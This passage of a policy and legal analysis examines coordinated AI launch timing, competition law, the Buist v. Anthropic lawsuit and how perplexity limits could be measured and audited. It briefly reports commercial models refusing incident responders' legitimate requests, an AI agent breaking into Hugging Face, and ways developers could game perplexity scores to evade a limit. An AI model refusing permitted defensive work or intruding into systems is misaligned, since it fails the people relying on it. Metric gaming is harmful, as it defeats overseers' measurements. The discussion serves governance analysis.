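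Open-weight models can shorten the time before attackers find a substitute. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If attackers found a substitute after 5.5 months on average, a 24-week head start would succeed 47% of the time instead of 58%. Attackers may need longer than the release gap, though, to get a model they can use. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download the model can't run it.

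Commey compares four policies. Giving defenders a head start and then publishing open weights with safeguards scores best in the baseline case, at −1.067. Publishing those weights immediately scores nearly as well, at −1.112. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control scores −1.459, and publishing weights with minimal restrictions scores −1.955. But the best head start lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum in Commey's model, so it isn't a practical recommendation.

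The ranking also changes with the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access came first in 32.3%. These percentages depend on which combinations the modeller chose to include, so they aren't probabilities.

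Most launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count as controlled access in this model because the developer keeps the weights. The results are therefore more relevant to who should get an AI model first than to which day it should launch.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. A shared launch condition that only required stricter refusals could worsen this problem, so it would need exceptions for people responding to attacks.

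### What customers lose while they wait

Delays would hurt customers mainly through higher prices. Zhang and colleagues estimate that new models lower the price of a given quality of AI by about 70% a year. At that rate, delaying every launch by a month would leave customers paying about 11% more on any given day than they otherwise would, and a 24-week delay would leave them paying about 74% more. These differences would stay the same as long as development continued at the same speed.

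The three agreements would delay releases and raise prices by different amounts. If every developer launched on one day each quarter and models were ready at random times, the average wait would be six and a half weeks and prices would be about 16% higher. If four developers took turns, one a month, the average wait would be two months and prices would be about 22% higher. Developers would plan around known dates, so the actual waits and price increases should be smaller. A month of required testing would raise prices by at most 11%, and by less for companies that would have tested anyway.

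For every $100 billion that customers spend on AI in a year, a permanent one-month delay would cost them roughly $10 billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it prevented more than $10 billion of accident damage a year on average. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much damage it would prevent, and much of the disagreement about coordination is over that amount.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, if anything, developers invest too little in new models. The sales developers take from one another amount to only three quarters of the benefit customers receive without paying for it. Because this calculation leaves out accidents, it counts against delay for its own sake but not against testing.

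The four subscribers who are suing over the alleged slowdown agreement argue that it would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. In their complaint, they accuse the companies of wanting to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But in the dilemma above, a company that tests alone earns $72 million while its careless rival earns $112 million. Individual accountability would work only if lawsuits, regulators or customers made the careless company pay much more for its accidents.

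Delays could also damage developers' finances. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that frontier models have only a few months after release before competition reduces their profits, and that every week of delay uses up some of that time. This is a strong objection to delaying one company alone, but it is weaker if everyone waits, because the newer models that would take the company's customers also arrive later. Even then, the company receives its revenue later, which matters if it has borrowed heavily to build data centres.

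### Newcomers and companies outside the agreement

Established companies could use any of these agreements to protect themselves, but taking turns would be the easiest to use this way. A newcomer would need its competitors to give it a slot. If the calendar were full, it would have to wait or persuade everyone else to launch less often. A shared launch day would be easier to join, though a small company's model would probably get very little attention beside new ones from OpenAI and Google.

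Shared conditions can also keep newcomers out, because testing costs much the same for a small developer as for a large one. If the required tests cost $5 million, they would take 5% of the revenue from a model that earns $100 million, but half from one that earns $10 million. The agreement could exempt models well below the frontier, or a government could pay for the tests.

A large developer that refuses to join could undermine any of the three agreements. A month of testing would probably leave American developers ahead of most open-weight competitors. A 24-week wait could use up their entire lead, since five and a half months falls within the UK institute's estimate of the gap. Waiting might slow some outsiders, who couldn't learn from a model they hadn't seen, but others would move ahead and take customers.

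Price also matters when a developer outside the coordination has a less capable model. The UK institute estimated that one long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, and may not need the best model.

Gan estimated what happens when only one of three companies slows development. A common rule that slowed all three would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one slowed by the same amount, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. One company's slowdown would therefore provide only about 27% of the common rule's benefit.

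The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the calculation as an illustration. The calculation doesn't cover the more likely case, in which most large developers join and one stays out. That would presumably achieve more than 27%. Still, a launch agreement that left out a company with a comparable model would have the same problem, because the public gets the risky capability from whichever company launches first.

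### Everyone's tests in the same month

Same-day launches could easily overload the people who test models. Suppose each team at an outside testing group can examine one model at a time and needs 20 business days, the period in the European Union's code of practice. If six developers wanted to launch on the same day, the group would need six teams for four weeks and would have little work for them for the rest of the quarter. With only one team, the first model to pass would be held for five months until the last one passed. The group could instead give each model only a few days, but that would defeat the purpose of waiting for the tests.

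The one clear advantage of taking turns is that it spreads the testing work evenly. Shared conditions would spread it less evenly, because developers sometimes finish at the same time and would have to queue. A company could also submit an unfinished model early to hold its place. Charging for tests and using the money to hire more testers would be simpler than rationing launch dates.

A shared release day could burden customers or help them. When four large developers launched models in one week in September 2026, The Business Index wrote that the real deadline pressure fell on whoever had to choose between them. But if developers released on a fixed day each quarter, a company that buys AI could plan for it, compare all the new models at once, and then ignore the market until the next one. Security teams, however, would have to prepare for every new model's capabilities on the same day.

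### Safety as a cover for a cartel

Some critics think safety is a pretext. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse, though they also propose a structure for talks on safety. Madhavi Singh wants regulators to oversee Project Glasswing, the programme that helped Mozilla fix Firefox, so that it doesn't become a front for an illegal cartel.

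The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that improves safety can also raise profits. Developers in a cartel would have a reason to release models less often than they would if they competed, and they could easily present the delays as caution. A developer could also grant early access to its business partners as a favour and deny it to their competitors.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that cooperation between competitors isn't harmful in itself and should be judged by whether it restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. The same-day and turn-taking agreements are hard to defend by this standard, whatever their legal status, because, unlike a shared condition for release, they hold back models that have already passed every test.

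Companies could still abuse a shared condition by requiring six months of tests when one month would be enough. Outsiders could check for this if the companies published the terms and let the testers decide how much time they need. The agreement should also let any company launch as soon as its model passes. A cartel would object to that term in particular, because a member that was ready early could take customers from the others without breaking the rules.

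## When does an agreement on timing break competition law?

A company may legally match a rival's launch date, but two companies that agree to hold back finished models probably break the law in both the United States and the European Union, even if they do it for safety. A shared safety test is usually legal, as long as each company still decides for itself when to launch.

### What US law prohibits

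The main US law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under it, and a court can fine a guilty company $100 million or more. The Clayton Act also lets customers sue for three times what they lost.

Companies don't have to sign anything to make an agreement. The Supreme Court looks for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which can consist of a proposal and the actions that follow it. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, named all eight as recipients, and asked them to restrict how cheaply other cinemas could show their best films. The distributors then imposed most of the restrictions it asked for. The Court found a conspiracy, without proof that any two distributors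 had spoken to each other, because each took part knowing that the plan needed the others.

A company that acts alone makes no agreement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

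Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies can't defend these by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then respond with a benefit to competition, such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win if a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit. Plaintiffs seldom get past the first step, so the choice of rule often decides the case.

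A joint pause is in form a limit on output. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court said such limits are "ordinarily condemned" as illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college teams can't hold a football season without some agreement among themselves. It still struck down their limit on televised games. AI developers would struggle to use the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

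### When matching behaviour is evidence

The leading case on parallel conduct, *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), is about release timing. The Crest, a cinema in a Baltimore suburb, asked the major film distributors for new films on their first run, and every distributor refused, reserving first runs for downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict because each distributor had its own reason to prefer cinemas with larger audiences. A jury may consider matching behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but the behaviour doesn't prove one.

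*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to bring. Telephone and internet subscribers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because it described little besides parallel conduct, and each company had its own reasons not to expand. A complaint must now contain facts that suggest an agreement. The Court accepted in a footnote that parallel conduct could suggest one if it probably didn't result from "chance, coincidence, independent responses to common stimuli, or mere interdependence".

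That list covers nearly every innocent explanation for two AI models coming out on the same day. Conferences and government clearances are common stimuli, and reactive releases and tacit coordination are forms of interdependence. Tacit coordination therefore doesn't break section 1, even if it harms customers as much as a secret agreement would.

Judges call the additional evidence they look for "plus factors". In 2015, the federal appeals court for California and other western states described them as actions that are largely inconsistent with companies acting alone but largely consistent with explicit coordination. Common examples are a motive to conspire, behaviour that would cost a company money unless its rivals did the same, and an unusual amount of contact between the companies. In the 2015 case, guitar makers had adopted similar rules on advertised prices and attended the same trade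 meetings. The court upheld the dismissal because each maker had reason to give in to a powerful retailer that wanted those rules, and the meetings gave them only an opportunity to agree.

Holding back a finished AI model could be a strong plus factor, because a company normally loses customers by waiting unless its rivals wait too. But the plaintiff would have to rule out server shortages and failed tests as reasons for the delay. Shared launch dates add very little to the case, since they have been hardly more common than would be expected by chance. Anthropic's reported decision in February 2026 to launch 15 minutes early would help the defence, because it suggests the company was trying to get ahead of OpenAI.

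### Why safety is a difficult defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers kept its members from competing on price by banning them from discussing fees until a client had chosen whom to hire. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would produce cheap, dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful.

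This is a serious problem for AI developers, because their best argument for coordination is that rivalry pushes them to skip safety tests. Making that argument in court would mean claiming that competition makes their products dangerous, much as the engineers did.

However, the Court also said that professional norms can be legal if they regulate competition in a way that promotes it. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so developers could argue that a common test lets customers compare models and rewards the company whose model is safer. This argument is much stronger for the test and the publication of its results than for a promise to delay a launch.

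Felstead suggests that a court might also be more sympathetic to pauses that follow a failed test, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. That may be right, but judges would have to weigh a benefit unrelated to competition, and a careful company lawyer wouldn't rely on their agreeing to do so. Even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation and the threat of treble damages.

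### Carmakers that held back cleaner cars

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over equipment that reduced smog. According to the complaint, the carmakers had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing it. They shared their patents, and none would install a new device before a date they had all accepted.

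The complaint described three joint delays. In 1961 the companies agreed to wait until the 1963 models before equipping cars outside California with a device that recirculated engine fumes, although they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing to. They later delayed an improvement to the same device. In early 1964 they agreed not to introduce new exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from independent manufacturers. This triggered a legal requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models, which the carmakers met.

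The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers paid no fine and admitted nothing, but they accepted a ban on such agreements and had to license patents on the equipment for free. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether the alleged conduct was illegal, so the case is a weak precedent. Its facts are still the closest to an agreement on AI launch dates, since direct competitors allegedly decided together when a finished technology would reach customers. The case also illustrates the danger that when every company says something will take three years, officials may have nobody to contradict them until an outsider does it sooner.

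In the second case, which led to large fines, the European Commission found in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded on cleaning systems for diesel cars between 2009 and 2014. These systems spray a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. At technical meetings, the companies agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and shared an understanding of how much fluid the cars would use. Each therefore knew that its rivals wouldn't clean exhaust much better than the law required, although the technology was available.

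The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have been fined about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, not on price fixing or market sharing. It took no action against other parts of the cooperation, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on dosing software.

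A joint limit on how fast AI models improve would resemble the tank agreement, because competitors would again be agreeing on how good their products may become. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal that developers agree on limits to AI capability has the same form. Agreeing on a common method for testing models is closer to agreeing on the filler neck, which affected how products worked together but left companies free to improve them.

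The main difference is that the carmakers allegedly held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back technology that might endanger it. That difference matters morally and would probably affect whether a government chose to sue, but under *Professional Engineers* it is a poor legal defence in the United States.

European law gives the safety argument for a joint delay a little more weight. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, but it exempts some that promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, customers must receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and enough competition must remain. The Commission's guidelines also allow companies to count certain wider benefits, such as cleaner air, when the people who benefit are largely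 the companies' customers. AI developers could try this argument, since so many people use their products, but they would still have to prove that the danger was real and that nothing less than a joint delay would reduce it.

Developers would also have to judge for themselves whether they qualified for an exemption. The Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes, and its only "soft safe harbour" for standards set by competitors is for sustainability standards. It can still give informal guidance on new questions, but this is not an exemption.

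### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei called for slower development, four AI subscribers filed the first lawsuit over the supposed agreement. *Buist v. Anthropic* names Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google as defendants. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide.

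Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes in detail the complaint, which makes a single claim under section 1. The plaintiffs argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly have agreed to restrain output and quality. They ask for treble damages, an injunction to end the agreement, and a jury trial. They don't claim that the companies agreed on launch dates, but they argue that the slowdown agreement has already changed each company's incentives to invest and release models.

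The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other executives accepted it in their replies. Stan quotes the complaint as describing an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". An agreement isn't legal just because it was made publicly. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs because competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly joining a plan that someone has put to all of them.

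But the companies must have joined the agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" endorses an opinion, and Hassabis said that the details still needed work. Nobody specified how much to slow development, when to start or how the companies would check on one another. OpenAI committed to outside evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing development. The plaintiffs' best quotation may be Altman's later remark that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though that is also an opinion about what should happen.

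The *Buist* plaintiffs can point to many statements but very little conduct, since the four defendants launched as many models in the weeks after Amodei's essay as in the weeks before it. This is almost the opposite of the weakness in *Twombly*, where the subscribers could point to years of parallel conduct but no statements in which the companies agreed. A company can break section 1 before an agreement takes effect, but the launch record makes it harder to believe that these companies had made one.

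Amodei had said that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI needn't wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs' complaint also presents the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. This argument is unconvincing, because a company unsure of the law ought to ask before it acts, and Altman may have thought that the safety work he described was already legal.

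Part of the complaint concerns requests to the government. US law protects joint requests by competitors for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition, under a doctrine from *Noerr* (1961). The employees' statement of July 2026 was mainly such a request. The plaintiffs quote its reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which could help show a motive for an agreement but also implies that none existed in July.

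Even if the companies agreed, the subscribers must still show that they lost money. They paid the same subscription price as before, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that the companies allegedly charged full price for a product that was improving too slowly. Zhang and colleagues' estimate that the price of a given quality of AI falls by about 70% a year gives a rough idea of the loss. If an agreement delayed every improvement by a month, a $20 subscription would be worth about $1.90 less each month than it should be. Trebled damages would be $5.70 a month per subscriber, or $57 million a month for 10 million subscribers.

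According to Levine, the plaintiffs concede that a slowdown agreed in September couldn't yet have affected the products on sale, because models take months to develop. They can't win damages without an actual loss, but they can still seek an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss. To calculate damages later, they would also need to show how fast the models would have improved without the agreement, and only the companies have the records to estimate that.

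The case probably matters mainly because of the records it could uncover. The plaintiffs allege that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July. If a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand notes and messages from any such meetings, which would be better evidence of an agreement than anything the executives posted. If a judge dismisses the case before then, the documents will probably stay private.

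The case was still at the complaint stage when Levine last reported on it, on 3 October 2026. The plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded. No judge had certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other three companies' responses were due on 15 October. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

If the court finds that nobody accepted Amodei's proposal, the subscribers will lose, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still object to the proposal itself under a separate law against unfair methods of competition. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that law, but the FTC has used it against companies that merely invited a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a public earnings call how the company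 would end a price war with its only major competitor. An FTC case over Amodei's essay seems unlikely, because he asked the government for permission and gave safety as his reason.

### Who could give permission?

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani. The government wouldn't have to take part in these conversations. A federal agency can't fully provide such a waiver on its own. It can promise not to sue, but only Congress could also stop customers and state attorneys general from suing.

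The main routes to legal protection, most of which Felstead discusses, differ in how much they cover:

| Route | Who provides it | What developers would gain | What would remain risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | A statement of whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan | Suits by customers and states, or a change of policy |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | A general description of the safety work that the agencies accept | The same suits, because guidelines don't bind courts |
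| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Existing law | The rule of reason for joint research, and the chance to avoid treble damages | Any agreement that restricts output |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Congress | Protection from antitrust suits over the exchange | Agreements to delay models |
| Legal duty to stop at a set danger threshold | Congress | No agreement for anyone to challenge | Anything the companies agree beyond that duty |

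Felstead would build on these tools. Congress could extend the research law to cover delays that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with a time limit. It could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The agencies could act more quickly by replacing the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Felstead worries that uncertainty deters even legal cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on sale, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

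Felstead reported that by June 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and that several submissions asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. These guidelines could describe when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. A business review letter is slower and covers only the plan that the companies submit, but they would have to write that plan down to request one.

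Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also preferred guidance to an exemption, and almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked whether competing AI companies need special protection when they slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities for safety. One respondent said industries had long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that if agencies began to accept safety as a reason for less competition, they would soon have to consider many other social goals. The Chamber published a selection of answers without saying how many people held each view, so the answers show a range of expert opinion but little about how common each view was.

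Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies already have several legal routes to joint safety work, and more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Hanley and Rao's charge that the request is a ruse is most convincing for a broad exemption. Companies can already share much of their safety research legally, so a broad exemption would mainly add permission to restrain competition. But "ruse" implies bad faith, and a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would need the same permission. A waiver that covered conversations but not agreements on output or dates would be harder to abuse, but it wouldn't be enough for the coordinated limits on progress that Amodei wants.

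The first response from a US competition authority was hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He described this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His suspicion of exemptions doesn't rule out guidance, and as a commissioner he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

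The companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase suggests an attempt to keep competitors out. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wanted Congress to regulate AI and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The European Commission doesn't appear to have taken a public position. Constantin reported that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance by the time Altman answered Amodei's essay.

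### Four choices for Alder and Birch

Suppose a developer called Alder announces that it will launch on Thursday, and a competitor called Birch moves its own launch to the same day. This is legal in both the United States and Europe, even if Birch does it every time. European courts let companies adapt intelligently to what competitors do or are likely to do. Birch can also legally hold back a finished model because it guesses that Alder is waiting. But if Birch posted that it would hold its model until autumn provided that Alder did the same, the FTC could call that an invitation to collude.

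Now suppose Alder's chief executive privately tells Birch's that Alder will launch on 12 March. US courts don't treat an exchange of information as illegal per se, and Birch might use the date to launch first, on the 11th. But if Birch replied with its own date and both companies then kept their launches apart, a jury could infer an agreement. Sending the dates through a shared cloud partner wouldn't protect the companies if both understood that the partner was passing them on.

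European law is stricter about the private message. A single exchange of future plans can be illegal if it removes uncertainty about how competitors will behave. A launch date for a flagship model would very likely count as sensitive, since the Commission's guidelines already include future product characteristics that matter to customers. Courts presume that a company that receives such information and stays in the market uses it, unless the company proves otherwise. Birch's safest response would be to object clearly in writing and report the message to the authorities.

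Agreeing on a common test is legally much safer than agreeing on timing. Alder and Birch could agree to have outside testers examine every model for 20 business days and publish the results, while each company decided for itself when to launch. Customers would gain information, and a company with a safer model could use the results to compete. The companies should let other developers help write the test, and should not share launch dates while writing it. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a heater manufacturer to sue a gas industry association that had refused its product a seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas to heaters without the seal.

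The agreement becomes riskier if Alder and Birch also promise not to launch until the 20 days are over, or not to launch a model that fails. That promise would stop them from skipping the tests, but it would also limit what they can sell. Felstead considers a similar scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a failed test makes the developer pause work on the model and other developers pause work on similar ones. If each company paused voluntarily, there would be little legal risk, while a formal agreement could be illegal per se. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

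Felstead argues more broadly that whatever makes a pause reliable also makes it easier to prove in court. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would reassure Alder that Birch was keeping its word, but they would also give a plaintiff the exact terms of the agreement. A short, open condition tied to testing would have a reasonable chance of being upheld under the rule of reason, but its legality would depend on the details.

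Finally, suppose Alder and Birch have both finished and tested their models and agree to wait another six months. A US court would probably treat this as a limit on output and find it illegal per se. The European Commission would probably call it a restriction by object, which means the Commission would not have to prove the agreement's effects. It could fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, customers would pay about 83% more for a given quality of AI than if the models had come out on time.

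Encouragement from officials wouldn't protect the two companies either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to keep the price up argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this was not a defence, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant immunity. Alder could legally delay its release if an official asked it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, because the decision would be its own. But it could not then promise Birch that it would keep waiting.

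## How could open coordination on timing be supervised?

A public body could supervise a shared waiting period before launches fairly easily, because it would mainly have to hold each finished model for a fixed time and record two dates. A joint limit on how capable models may become, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026, would be much harder to supervise. Developers would reach such a limit during training, often months before outsiders see anything, so inspectors would have to work inside the companies.

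### What should trigger a delay?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

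Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the actual tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 2 × 4, or 2.83, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

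Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is harsh but understandable, since Altman and Brockman named no first limit, inspector or penalty. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had been a little more specific eight days earlier, saying he expected new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

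Any agreement on timing would have to come quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss covers only pre-training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137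 on a combined measure of capability, against o3's 149. A loss limit set between the two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) adds, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored 127.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. His third objection was that a limit on pre-training would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

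OpenAI's record supports the first objection. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might have stopped GPT-4.5 but very little else that OpenAI released before 2026.

A limit on perplexity that doesn't stop all progress could still slow it considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones were more capable, but that they improved only about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over exactly, especially once companies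 under a limit put all their effort into the later stages.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly, but each would need its own threshold, which would give developers more to disagree about.

A failed safety test could trigger a delay instead, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, where developers of similar models also pause. Felstead says they resume after meeting safety thresholds set in advance. Somebody has to decide which models are similar, and a company about to launch will think its own is different.

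If coordination covers only launches, the simplest trigger for a delay is a planned launch. Every model above a certain capability would wait for outside tests, even if no one suspected a problem.

### Who takes the measurements?

Under a limit on pre-training perplexity, a developer can't be the only judge of its own model's score, because every developer would want a bad one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any test containing a Z.

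An auditor would notice that, but a milder version would also work. The developer of the better model above, which has a log-perplexity of 0.69, could train it to assign one symbol a probability of one in a million. If that symbol makes up 1% of the test text, the score would worsen to 0.82. By this measure, the developer would have undone about ten months of progress at the current rate, but the model would be nearly as useful as before.

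Scores can mislead even when developers report them honestly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models give a passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities might be 0.69 and 0.53. The second model would look about a year more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely remove this problem if both models read the same text. OpenAI measured its scores on its own code, so a neutral body would need to prepare a different test.

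Larsen and colleagues think a third party could do that fairly easily. Its auditors would also have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It would sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen the model's score on ordinary prediction.

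The White House Accord already calls for outside auditors, who report to an independent committee of each company's own board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This could work well for finding faults within one company. It is less suitable for a joint delay, because the other participants also need to know whether the company kept its promise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested perplexity as a topic. Those meetings could produce a limit, but competitors shouldn't decide whether one of them has crossed it. Larsen and colleagues, who support the idea of a limit despite its flaws, want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, which Pachocki didn't propose.

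### Keeping launch plans from rivals

A body that schedules tests has to know roughly when each developer will finish its next model. The developer's rivals would like to know this too, so the body would need an information firewall, a set of rules that keeps confidential data away from anyone who could use it to compete.

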